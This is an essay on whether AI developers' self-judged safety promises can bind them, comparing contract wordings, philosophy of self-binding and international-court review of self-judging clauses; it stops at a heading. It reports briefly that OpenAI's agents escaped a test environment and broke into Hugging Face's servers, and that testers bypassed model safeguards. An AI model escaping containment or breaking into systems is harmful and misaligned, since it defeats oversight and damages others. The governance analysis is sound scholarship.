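# Whether AI developers' self-assessed safety obligations can have binding force

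## What is a self-assessed safety obligation, and what would it mean for it to bind?

A self-assessed obligation is a duty whose holder decides for itself when the duty applies, what it requires or whether its own conduct meets it. Treaties contain such duties, and so do contracts, product-safety rules and company policies. Since 2023 several frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published promises of this kind about severe risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. An invented example:

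> We will not deploy a model with High cyber capability unless we judge our safeguards sufficient.

Does a company give up any freedom by publishing this sentence? A related question reached the courts on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

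The invented clause would appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, reports that twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. "High" names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A threshold tied to a response is called an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to do so.

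The primer's worked example considers a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that cannot secure the weights this well should not even store the model.

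Even a threshold that looks precise is hard to test a model against. The direct experiment would have novices try to build a real weapon with the model and some basic equipment, so nobody can run it. Evaluators instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen or, far more often, sets of questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A low score suggests that the model is well short of the threshold, unless the testers prompted it badly. A high score may only show that the model had memorised similar questions. Someone therefore has to judge whether the model counts as "High", because the score alone does not settle it.

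### Five powers

At least five powers are at work in the invented clause, and different people can hold them.

Whoever writes a safety obligation decides what it covers. The invented clause covers a decision to deploy, which on an ordinary reading means a release to users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. A developer could comply with the clause and still have this happen, because the clause doesn't cover testing.

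Another power is deciding when the duty applies. The clause requires nothing until someone finds that a model has High cyber capability. Deciding whether the developer has met the duty is a separate power, which the company reserves to itself with the words "we judge". Similar language dates from the early days of safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to develop and deploy their models further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

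The clause doesn't mention amendment, so the developer that wrote it can also change, weaken or abandon it. A framework may also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer suspend or weaken the duty in stated circumstances. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests one for when a rival that ignores such commitments is close to building more capable models. There is a decent argument for this, since a careful firm that pauses while a careless one overtakes it may not make anyone safer. But it also leaves the developer to judge how close the rival is.

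The last element is the power to punish a breach. Customers and employees can do this informally by leaving, and a regulator or court can do it with an order or a fine.

Developers do most of the judging, mainly because they hold the models, the data and much of the expertise. Bengio and colleagues describe this imbalance. Companies usually limit what they disclose about training data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot build their own copy to check a claim. Developers also work with internal models that are more capable than any the public can use. And there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

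Expertise is probably the weakest part of this explanation, because skilled outsiders exist. In 2024, testers at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, easily got round the safeguards of leading models. But outsiders tend to lack access. Developers have access, but they also have a stake in the result. A developer that finds its own safeguards inadequate may lose customers to a faster competitor, while much of the harm from wrongly finding them adequate would fall on other people.

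One party need not hold all five powers. A developer can write a duty that somebody else judges, and the California suit is an example, at least in part. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), one claim, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. If the case gets that far, a court will decide whether those statements misled people, and it could impose injunctions, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has yet ruled on any part of the suit, and OpenAI's spokesperson said it appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The other claim, public nuisance, rests on a duty set by law and does not depend on OpenAI's promises.

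In the reverse arrangement, called self-certification, a legislature can write the standard and let each company declare that it complies. For example, a statute might forbid the release of any model with inadequate cyber safeguards but require only a signed statement that the safeguards are adequate. On the day of release, only the developer would judge whether the model meets the standard.

| Power | Internal policy, never published | Published promise, open to a deception claim | Statutory standard with self-certification |
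|---|---|---|---|
| To write the duty | Developer | Developer | Legislature |
| To decide when it applies | Developer | Developer first, court afterwards | Developer first |
| To decide whether the developer has met it | Developer | Developer first, court afterwards | Developer, by formal declaration |
| To change or leave it | Developer | Developer, for the future | Legislature |
| To punish a breach | Nobody outside the company | Court | Regulator or court, if it finds the declaration false |

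A law can divide the power to define a safety obligation between the legislature and the developer. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The legislature decided that there must be a duty and what subjects it must cover, but the developer still chooses most of the content.

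### Two senses of "bind"

A duty is legally binding when a court or other authority can find a breach and impose a consequence. It is binding in practice when it leads its holder to act against their immediate interest. A duty can bind in one sense without binding in the other, and people who disagree about whether safety frameworks "bind" often have different senses in mind.

A statute might fine developers $2,500 for every late safety report. A developer busy with a launch could file late, pay the fine, and do the same next quarter. The duty would be legally binding but would not change the company's conduct, because the company would treat the fine as a cost of doing business. If California proves its case against OpenAI, the Unfair Competition Law will be a less clear-cut example, since it applied to the company all along and, by the state's account, did not restrain it.

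By contrast, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced new models that had set off early warnings, or for which they could not rule out that further tests would show that a threshold had been crossed. The developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, under frameworks they had adopted voluntarily. Safeguards cost money and irritate some users, so the duty seems to have been binding in practice.

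This is only suggestive evidence. The definition requires the holder to act *because of* the duty, and a company that feared a scandal or a lawsuit might have added the same safeguards without a framework. Internal records showing that the company accepted an expensive delay because of its framework would be stronger evidence. The general record gives some reason for doubt. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues for if-then commitments but concedes that, in the long run, voluntary ones will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

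### What a challenger would have to prove

According to an old objection, a duty that its holder can declare fulfilled at will is not a duty. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on how the duty is worded.

Suppose a developer promises to apply safeguards before it deploys a model with High cyber capability, and qualifies the promise in one of five ways. A week before release, its own red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) gets past the safeguards in two hours. The executives read the report and release the model unchanged. Here is what an outsider who alleges a breach would have to prove under each wording, from the loosest to the strictest.

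1. **"If it wishes."** No proof would help. A developer that added no safeguards did not wish to add any, and the promise allowed for that. Lawyers call this an illusory promise: words in the form of a promise that leave the speaker free to do as it likes, and so create no contract.
2. **"As it deems necessary."** The outsider must prove that the executives did not hold the view they claimed to hold, or never formed one. An internal message that read "nowhere near enough, but we ship Friday" would go a long way. The red team's report would not be enough by itself, because people can read a bad report and honestly discount it.
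3. **"As it determines in good faith."** Good faith means honest judgement for the purpose that the discretion serves. The outsider can therefore win by proving dishonesty, or by proving that the executives let the launch date settle a question about safety. Some courts add a minimum of rationality, and then a decision that nobody could defend on the evidence also fails.
4. **"As it reasonably determines."** Nobody's state of mind has to come into it. The outsider must prove that a reasonable developer with the same information would not have reached this decision, and the red team's report becomes the centre of the case. Reasonable developers can differ, though, so this one might be wrong and still have kept its promise.
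5. **"As necessary."** This is an objective standard, a test that an outsider applies on the facts. The outsider must prove that the safeguards fell short of what the risk required. An honest and careful developer that made a mistake is in breach.

The difference between "deems necessary" and "determines in good faith" may be smaller than it looks. Some treaties contain self-judging clauses, which use phrases such as "if the state considers" or "in the state's opinion" to leave a decision to the state that owes the duty. Schill and Briese (2009) argue in *If the State Considers* that these clauses generally leave an international court's jurisdiction intact and change only the standard of review, so the court can still ask whether the state acted in good faith. A court that read a company's promise the same way would treat the two wordings almost alike, but treaty practice does not settle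 how a domestic court reads a corporate policy.

A party has much more discretion under the words "deems necessary" than under "necessary". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that necessity was not purely a matter for a party's own judgement, because the treaty excepted "necessary" security measures and did not mention what a party considered necessary.

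Schill and Briese add that an element of a clause should be treated as self-judging only if the text makes that plain. By that rule, the invented clause at the start is only partly self-judging. The words "we judge" apply to whether the safeguards are sufficient but not to "High cyber capability", so an outsider could argue that the model in fact had that capability, whatever the developer's tests showed. A developer could close this gap by stating elsewhere in the framework that a model counts as High only when the company's own reviewers classify it that way.

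The strictest wording is not always the best for challengers, because "as necessary" obliges them to show how much safety was necessary, and for AI models there is no agreed measure and little public data. A test of honesty requires different evidence. Litigation can force a company to hand over its emails, and one email may establish bad faith without anyone having to settle how dangerous the model was. California has pleaded its case both ways. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested models without adequate safeguards, which is a claim about what the company believed. It also alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", which does not depend on what the company believed.

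## Can anyone be bound by a duty of which they are the judge?

Four of the five wordings in the list above leave an outsider something to prove, provided that a court will hear the case. Now take the court away, so that the developer's own verdict on its conduct is final. A sceptic has a short argument that no duty is left:

1. Whoever can release himself from a duty at will is not bound by it.
2. The final judge of a duty can release himself from it at will.
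3. Therefore, the final judge of his own duty is not bound by it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Most of the philosophical literature is about whether a power of release destroys a duty, but the premise that a final judge has this power is probably the weaker one.

### Hobbes's sovereign

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that someone who can release himself from a duty is not bound by it. A sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, can repeal any law that troubles him, so Hobbes considers him free of it even before he repeals it. In general, Hobbes writes, "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht later applied much the same reasoning to states that judge their own treaty duties.

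The philosopher Marcus Singer gave the argument its modern form in "On Duties to Oneself" (1959). Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), sets out Singer's three claims: every duty owed to a person gives that person a right, whoever holds such a right can release the other party from the duty by giving it up, and nobody can release himself from an obligation. Someone who owed himself a duty would also hold the right, so he could release himself. The third claim rules that out, so Singer concluded that nobody has duties to himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* illustrates the problem with a $5 debt for a coffee. Someone who owes the money to a friend has to pay unless the friend says "My treat", but someone who owes it to himself can say "My treat" whenever he likes.

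A published safety promise is not obviously a duty that the developer owes to itself. Muñoz distinguishes whom a duty is owed to from what it merely concerns. If you promise a neighbour to water her petunias and then forget, you wrong the neighbour, not the petunias. A developer's promise concerns its own models, but if it is owed to anyone, it is owed to the customers, governments and members of the public who rely on it. The developer can't waive the promise on their behalf.

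A developer can often amend its own framework, which puts it in the position of Hobbes's sovereign. In the best-known reply to Hobbes, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that the sovereign is bound by the law until he repeals it. Muñoz agrees, and adds that a door can be locked even if it would unlock as soon as anyone tried to go through.

He also tests whether Hobbes's inference is a truth of logic. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, ◊p means that p is permissible. Hobbes's principle then becomes

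◊◊p → ◊p

In words, whatever it is permissible to make permissible is permissible already. Muñoz's counterexample is a state that bans birthday cakes but allows people to petition for an exemption. Consider three possible situations:

- w1: no petition, no cake
- w2: a petition, no cake
- w3: a petition and a cake

Suppose the law forbids baking a cake but exempts anyone who petitions. Anyone may petition, and someone who has petitioned may bake, but someone who hasn't may not. If ◊ means "the law permits" and p means "someone bakes a cake", then before the petition ◊◊p is true and ◊p is false. Similarly, a developer breaks its promise if it releases a forbidden model on Sunday without amending its framework, even if it could have amended the framework on Monday.

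Muñoz concedes, though, that even if a duty with an easy exit is a real duty, it may give its holder no reason to comply. A law against littering gives the sovereign a reason against littering *without changing the law*, which is different from a reason against littering. Muñoz's principle, Stability, is that if something is a reason for me not to do an act, its force can't depend on my not doing it. He thinks the same problem arises between two people. Suppose he has promised a friend a lift from the airport and knows that she would happily let him off. The promise is then a reason against failing to turn up without notice, but no reason to drive, because he could phone her and ask to be released.

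Janis Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks this concedes too much. We blame people who break their duties without excuse, and it makes no sense to blame someone for an act he had sufficient reason to do. So a duty that gives no reason to comply looks incoherent. Schaab instead denies that release is easy. The duty to fetch the friend disappears only if one asks first, not whenever one fails to turn up. He also borrows two cases from the philosopher Yuliya Kanygina. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who does so after weighing the risk against a possible breakthrough has released himself.

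Schaab is answering Paul Schofield, who says that a person who can waive a duty to himself is like a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. The comparison fails if releasing oneself from the duty takes serious thought. Schaab adds that even a detainee with the keys is somewhat restrained, though less than one without them.

Muñoz and Schaab may each be right about some frameworks. If one executive can rewrite a safety framework an hour before a launch, the framework gives the company little reason to hold the launch back. If a change needs a board vote, published reasons and thirty days' notice, the company has to either comply or take on a real burden to free itself. How far a developer is bound by a duty it can amend therefore depends a good deal on how hard the duty is to amend.

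### Judging and releasing

The sceptic must also claim that the final judge of his own duty can release himself from it at will. This confuses releasing someone from a duty with ruling that the duty has been met. A creditor who says "forget the $5" ends the debt. If a debtor keeps the only ledger and writes "paid" in it without paying, he still owes the money, even though nobody can correct the ledger and he may never have to hand the money over.

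Someone who judges her own duty is in the debtor's position. If she reads that a red team got past the safeguards in two hours, she can't simply choose to believe that they held. She can announce that they held, and if her word is final, the announcement settles what happens next, but it doesn't make the safeguards any better. Similarly, a referee without video review who awards a goal when the ball stopped short of the line has made a final but mistaken decision, because the rules define a goal by where the ball went, not by what the referee calls.

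Hobbes accepts part of this in the same chapter as his argument. He says that every judge, including the sovereign, may err about what is equitable, and that one who later sees his mistake must decide the next such case differently: "No man's error becomes his own law". But he treats written laws differently, because the sovereign can always settle a question about their meaning by legislating. In that case judging does become a kind of willing, since the judge can also change the law. A developer that interprets its framework and rewrites it in the same meeting comes close to this.

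An honest judge can also find against himself. Some developers seem to have done roughly that in 2025, when they applied extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

The sceptic is right that if the holder's verdict is final, the duty isn't legally binding, however conscientious the holder may be, because no court or other authority can find a breach. In chapter 27 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that without civil law each person is his own judge, "accused only by his own conscience". He still thought that such people could do wrong, since breaking a covenant would remain a sin even though it was no longer a crime.

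### When whatever seems right is right

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a deeper objection, because it applies to honest judges as much as to liars. A man decides to write "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward signs, and he can't define "S" in other words. A week later he feels something and writes "S" again. His only test of whether he has used the sign correctly is that it seems correct to him. Wittgenstein comments that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that talk of "right" has no place here. It wouldn't help the man to consult his memory again. Elsewhere, Wittgenstein compares such a check to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

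A developer that assesses itself is usually not in the diarist's position. One threshold in the Carnegie Endowment's primer is a chance of more than 10 percent that a novice with the model's help could make and release a catastrophic weapon. The words are public and describe events in the world, so an estimate can be false even if no outsider ever checks it, just as a carpenter working alone can get a length wrong. Readers of Wittgenstein disagree about whether following a rule requires other people who actually check, or only the possibility that they could. If it requires actual checking, an assessment that the developer never shares is harder to count as following a rule.

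A developer could also put itself in the diarist's position by defining "High" only as "what our reviewers classify as High". The reviewers' classifications then couldn't be right or wrong, and neither could those of their successors two years later.

Public criteria still have to be applied, and phrases like "sufficient safeguards" leave reviewers a lot of discretion. They have less once they state their reasons. Suppose reviewers clear a model in March because it failed three of five laboratory tasks, and in June a new model passes all five. If they clear the June model too, they have to point to some other difference or admit that one of the verdicts was wrong. Later critics can hold them to this, even if they can't stop or reverse the release. This gives "right" and "wrong" a use, which is enough to answer Wittgenstein's objection. Whether the developer acts on the right answer is a separate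 problem.

### Three promises to stop

These points have different consequences for three promises that a developer might make while training a model.

Suppose an AI developer promises, "We will stop if we want to." A smoker could break this promise by wanting to stop and lighting up anyway. It is hard to see how a company could break it, because what a company wants is more or less what its executives decide. It keeps the promise whether it stops or carries on. Judging whether the condition is met amounts to making the decision, so the sceptic is right about this promise. It binds in neither sense, and a contract lawyer would call it illusory.

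Suppose the executives promise, "We will stop if we judge the risk above X," where X is the 10 percent chance from the primer. They can break this promise by concluding that the risk is 15 percent and continuing to train, or by announcing 5 percent while believing 15. They can't make themselves believe 5 percent because it would be convenient, so the argument does not defeat the promise. The promise binds in practice if they stop because they made it, when they would rather continue. It becomes legally binding only if a court may examine their judgement.

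Read literally, the promise requires nothing of a company that never assesses the risk, because the condition cannot be met without a judgement. To close this loophole, the promise needs to include a duty to assess the risk by a set date.

Suppose a company promises, "We will stop if we judge the risk above X, and we will publish our evidence and reasons." Anyone can check whether it has published a report, and critics can use the report to challenge the judgement without knowing what the executives believe. For example, the report might multiply three probabilities: a 40 percent chance that a novice gets a usable protocol from the model, a 50 percent chance that he can carry it out, and a 40 percent chance that he then manages to release the result.

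0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08

That is 8 percent, which is below the threshold. But a reader notices that novices succeeded in seven of ten attempts in the tests cited for the middle step.

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112

The risk is above 10 percent on the company's own evidence, so the company should have stopped. Customers and employees can act on this without a court, which makes the promise more likely to bind in practice. Publishing the report doesn't by itself make the promise legally binding, but it would give a court much better evidence than a search for incriminating emails. The company still chooses what goes into the report, and some evidence about weapons is too dangerous to publish.

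### Honest judges favour themselves

A sceptic can accept all of this and still make a psychological objection, that a judge in his own cause *could* find against himself but mostly won't, even if he is honest. Hobbes himself wrote that nearly everyone, perhaps everyone, is in some cases "blinded by self-love". Experiments provide good evidence for something like this.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 MBA students and randomly made one in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages of background, testimony and witness reports. A judge had read the same material and awarded the plaintiff $30,560, but the students didn't know the amount. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and stated what a fair settlement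 would be. Guesses close to the real award earned money or points towards a grade. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

In the control group of 26 pairs, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. Both sides had the same file and the same incentive to guess well, and roles were assigned at random, so the role itself seems to have produced the gap. The gap also hindered settlement. Thirty-five percent of these pairs failed to settle, and across the whole experiment, the guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't.

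Students in the other 23 pairs listed the weaknesses in their own case before they made their guesses. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, small enough to be due to chance, and 4 percent of the pairs failed to settle. Average legal costs fell by about half, from $27,308 to $13,478. In earlier work, the researchers had only told people about the bias, and this changed neither their guesses nor their rate of settlement. These people expected the other side to show the bias and seemed to think they themselves were immune.

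These were students who had held their roles for less than an hour, but there is evidence of the same bias in professionals. Babcock and colleagues cite studies in which experienced negotiators for teachers' contracts and experienced trial lawyers showed signs of it. Stark and Milyavsky summarise earlier research as showing that lawyers are, on average, prone to self-serving judgements of fairness. A finding about psychological experts is closer to the work of a safety team. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions in civil lawsuits, experts who believed that the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores than experts who were given the same case facts but believed that they worked for the defence.

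This evidence doesn't measure the size of the bias in a developer's risk assessment. A gap in dollars between two sides of a lawsuit doesn't convert into percentage points of risk. A developer's interests are also more mixed than a plaintiff's, since a catastrophe would hurt the company and its staff as well. But reviewers whose salaries and shares depend on a launch have more at stake than a student who stands to gain a few points towards a grade, and they hold their role for years.

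### What good faith can repair

A duty to judge in good faith deals well with the cheating in these examples. It rules out announcing 5 percent while believing 15, or choosing the number to suit the launch date. It arguably also rules out refusing to look at the evidence, since someone who does that has hardly made a judgement.

It does much less about a reviewer who is sincere but biased. Suppose the evidence supports any estimate of the risk between 6 and 18 percent, the limit is 10, and a team that wants to launch sincerely settles on 9. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* found that the judgements of people affiliated with an interested party shifted even when they had clear incentives to be objective. They said the same things in public and in private, which suggests that they believed them. A court that searched such a team's emails would find the same 9 percent estimate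 and no admission that it was false. A minimum standard of rationality would rule out an estimate of 1 percent, but not 9, because 9 is within the range the evidence supports.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of their experiments and related ones, trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively. That would explain why listing the weaknesses of one's own case reduced it and a warning did not. So a promise by reviewers to act in good faith will probably do little about bias. A clause that requires them to write down the best case that the model has crossed the threshold, before they give a number, has a better chance, and an outsider can check whether they complied.

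Even this might work less well inside a company than it did in the classroom, where students were predicting a neutral judge's ruling and there was a correct answer. Babcock and colleagues doubt that even experienced litigants learn from such answers, because it would take many disappointing verdicts to persuade someone that his own judgement was wrong and the judges weren't unfair. A developer with the final say on whether it has met its obligations has no outside verdicts to learn from.

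## How do international courts review a state that judges its own obligations?

In August 1946 the United States agreed to let other states sue it before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, but excluded matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". Those last words let the United States, rather than the Court, decide whether a dispute was domestic, even after being sued. Ten other states made similar reservations, and five of these are still in force, according to Eichberger's history of self-judging clauses, *Self-judgment in international law* (2024).

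In *Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), France sued Norway at the International Court of Justice over bonds that Norway and some Norwegian banks had issued to French investors. France wanted the bonds repaid in gold, which Norwegian currency legislation prevented. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except over matters that France itself considered domestic. Norway had made no such exception, but acceptances are reciprocal, so a defendant can rely on any limit in the acceptance of the state suing it. Norway therefore declared the bonds a domestic matter, among other objections. The Court accepted this objection and declined, by 12 votes to 3, to hear the dispute.

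The Court did not decide whether a reservation like France's was valid, because neither side had challenged it. It also did not decide what would happen if a government called a plainly international dispute domestic. Norway had conceded that this would be an abuse of right and would not stop the Court from acting. Basdevant seriously doubted that Norway had meant its opinion alone to settle the matter (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant*).

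### Lauterpacht's objection

Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, agreed that the Court could not hear the case but thought the majority's reason was wrong. He called France's exception an "automatic reservation" because the Court could only register the defendant's decision. In his view, the reservation voided France's entire acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so France had no basis for suing.

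His argument rests partly on the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs it, under which the Court settles any dispute about its jurisdiction. A state may accept very little of that jurisdiction, but it can't take the Court's place in deciding what it has accepted, just as it couldn't require the Court to rule without giving reasons.

His other argument applies well beyond the Court. France had bound itself only to the extent that France alone considered itself bound, so, he wrote, "it has undertaken no obligation", and its acceptance was only "a declaration of a political principle and purpose". He compared it to a contract under a potestative condition, a condition that depends on the will of the person who owes the duty. French law treats such a contract as void.

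Lauterpacht's claim resembles Hobbes's but is narrower. He accepted that treaties bind states even though most treaty disputes cannot be taken to a court. When two states disagree about a treaty that no court can interpret, neither has to accept the other's reading, whereas under the automatic reservation one state's reading settles the matter for both. Lauterpacht was asking what a court can treat as a legal undertaking, not whether a debt still exists when only the debtor has a record of it.

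Limiting the reservation to domestic matters didn't help either, because a state does almost everything on its own territory or under its own laws, so a government could call nearly any dispute domestic without obvious bad faith. The Court also couldn't save France's acceptance by striking out the last few words of the reservation, because France would not have accepted without them. India and South Africa had even cancelled earlier acceptances to add such words.

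He gave the most attention to good faith because he had changed his mind about it. In a 1953 report to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, he had argued that a state still had a real obligation because it must use such a reservation honestly. By 1957 he thought that a duty of good faith has legal meaning "only when room is left for an impartial finding" on whether the state has complied. The governments that made these reservations had accepted the duty but kept that finding for themselves. They said their own sense of propriety, public opinion and their reputations would restrain them. The Court also could not tell an arbitrary claim from a mistaken one without examining the merits of the dispute, which it had no power to do.

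How far a court can review a state's judgment of its own obligations depends on the kind of clause. An automatic reservation controls whether the Court may hear the case at all. A self-judging clause in a treaty that the Court already has the power to apply does not remove that power, so an impartial finding is still possible. A company's promise could take either form. A promise to act "as we deem necessary" leaves a court something to review, but a term that made the company's view conclusive in any proceedings would be much closer to the automatic reservations Lauterpacht attacked.

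France dropped the words "as understood by" its government from its declaration in 1959. That year the Court again avoided the question in Switzerland's case against the United States over seized assets. Lauterpacht, in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, again held that the reservation, this time the US one, put in question the validity of the state's whole acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

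After Bulgaria shot down an airliner with American passengers aboard, the United States sued, and Bulgaria relied on the American reservation. As Eichberger recounts, the United States first argued that its reservation did not permit arbitrary determinations made in bad faith. In 1960 it withdrew both the argument and the case, telling the Court that a determination under the reservation was an absolute bar to jurisdiction, even if arbitrary. It gave up the claim because it did not want judges to review its own future determinations.

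### A state must reserve the judgement expressly

In 1929 the scholar Robert Wilson wrote that each state presumably decided for itself whether a dispute fell within the subjects it had excluded from arbitration. The International Court of Justice reversed this presumption in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua's complaints included that the United States had mined its ports and imposed a trade embargo. The United States relied on its 1956 friendship treaty with Nicaragua, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests.

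The security exception in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers action that a state "considers necessary". The treaty before the Court did not include that wording, so the Court decided for itself what was necessary, and found that neither the mining nor the embargo was.

Arbitrators gave Argentina the same answer after its economic crisis of 1999–2002, when dozens of foreign investors brought claims under investment treaties. Argentina argued that it alone could decide what its security required. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the arbitrators replied that states which want this power say so expressly. According to Eichberger, every later tribunal in these disputes rejected Argentina's reading on similar grounds. A state therefore does not get the final say merely because the subject is as sensitive as war or national bankruptcy.

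### Good faith in *Djibouti v. France*

These rulings left open what judges should do when a state *has* expressly reserved the judgement for itself. When Schill and Briese wrote in 2009, the International Court of Justice had recently dealt with an example in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008).

Bernard Borrel, a Frenchman seconded to Djibouti's justice ministry, died in 1995. Djibouti's investigators concluded that he had killed himself, but a French inquiry found connections to high-ranking officials in Djibouti. In 2004 Djibouti asked France for its file on the case under a 1986 treaty on mutual assistance in criminal matters. The treaty let a state refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused.

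France argued that this decision was France's alone to make. Djibouti answered that each state could then refuse every request without having to account for its refusals. The Court held that France had "very considerable discretion" but had to exercise it in good faith, and that judges could check whether it had. *Declaration of Judge Keith* quotes an earlier ruling that good faith requires a party to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be realised. The purpose of the treaty in this case was the widest measure of judicial assistance.

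France passed the Court's review. According to a summary by IHRDA, an African human-rights institute, France refused to hand over the file because it contained declassified "defence secret" documents, as well as information and witness statements from another ongoing case. The Court accepted that these reasons fell within the exception. It did not ask whether handing over the file would really have harmed France, or order France to send the file with the sensitive pages removed.

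France lost on a smaller point. The treaty also required reasons for any refusal, and France's letter of 6 June 2005 gave none, according to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case. Citing the exception alone would not have been enough. International Law Observer, a legal blog, quotes the Court: "Some brief further explanation was called for." An explanation lets the refusing state "substantiate its good faith" and may show the other side how to change its request. Djibouti obtained a declaration that France had broken this duty, but it did not get the file.

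The investigating judge had reasons, but the letter omitted them. Djibouti could prove this breach by producing the letter, without evidence about French security or anyone's state of mind. A duty to explain a judgement can therefore have an objective standard even when the judgement itself does not. France could have met this duty with a few sentences.

### What a trade panel decides and what it leaves to the state

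Article XXI, the security exception that the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over from the GATT, lets a member state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". But the action must also relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments avoided a ruling on these words for decades. According to the Jean Monnet Program's teaching unit *Security Exceptions* (2025), no panel had interpreted the article before 2019.

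A dispute over road and rail transit ended this. From 2016 Russia required Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic to detour through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and it banned some of them outright. It had restricted the transit of certain farm goods in 2014. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that Article XXI was self-judging and that a panel had no jurisdiction to review Russia's use of it.

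In the WTO's *Russia* (2019), a panel had to decide how much the words "which it considers" leave to the state's judgment. The state might judge only whether its action is necessary, or also which interests are essential, or even whether there is an emergency. The panel conceded that the grammar allows the widest reading, but rejected it because the clause's three headings are there to limit the state's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the state also decided when they applied. Trade obligations would then rest on a potestative condition, meaning that they would depend on the state's own will. Lauterpacht had declared a whole instrument void because he found such a condition in it, whereas the panel avoided the condition by reading the clause more narrowly.

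The resulting test has four questions.

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations, and did the state act during it? The panel decides this on the facts. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. A political or economic quarrel is not enough unless it raises interests of defence or of law and order.
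2. What essential security interests are at stake? The state generally decides, but in good faith, so it can't relabel ordinary trade interests as security. It must describe the interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail it owes.
3. Could the measure protect those interests? The panel asks only for minimum plausibility. A measure fails if it is so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that nobody could plausibly have adopted it for that purpose.
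4. Was the measure necessary? The state decides. The panel does not look for a less harmful alternative.

Russia passed every part of the test, though it offered very little on the second question. It described the emergency through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, loss of control over a border, refugees and sanctions, and said it could not disclose more. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict. Responsibility for the conflict was not relevant to the panel's finding.

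Ukraine also argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The WTO panel agreed that they responded directly to the agreement's entry into force, but found this explanation incomplete because Ukraine's turn towards the EU was closely connected to the breakdown in relations. The exception therefore still applied despite the commercial motive.

This is an unusual test of good faith, because nobody examined what Russian officials believed. The third question concerns only whether the measure is plausible, so a government could pass it with a dishonest motive or fail it despite being honest. This helps the complainant, who doesn't have to find documents showing a dishonest motive, but the respondent will probably pass unless its measure makes no sense.

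### The measures that failed

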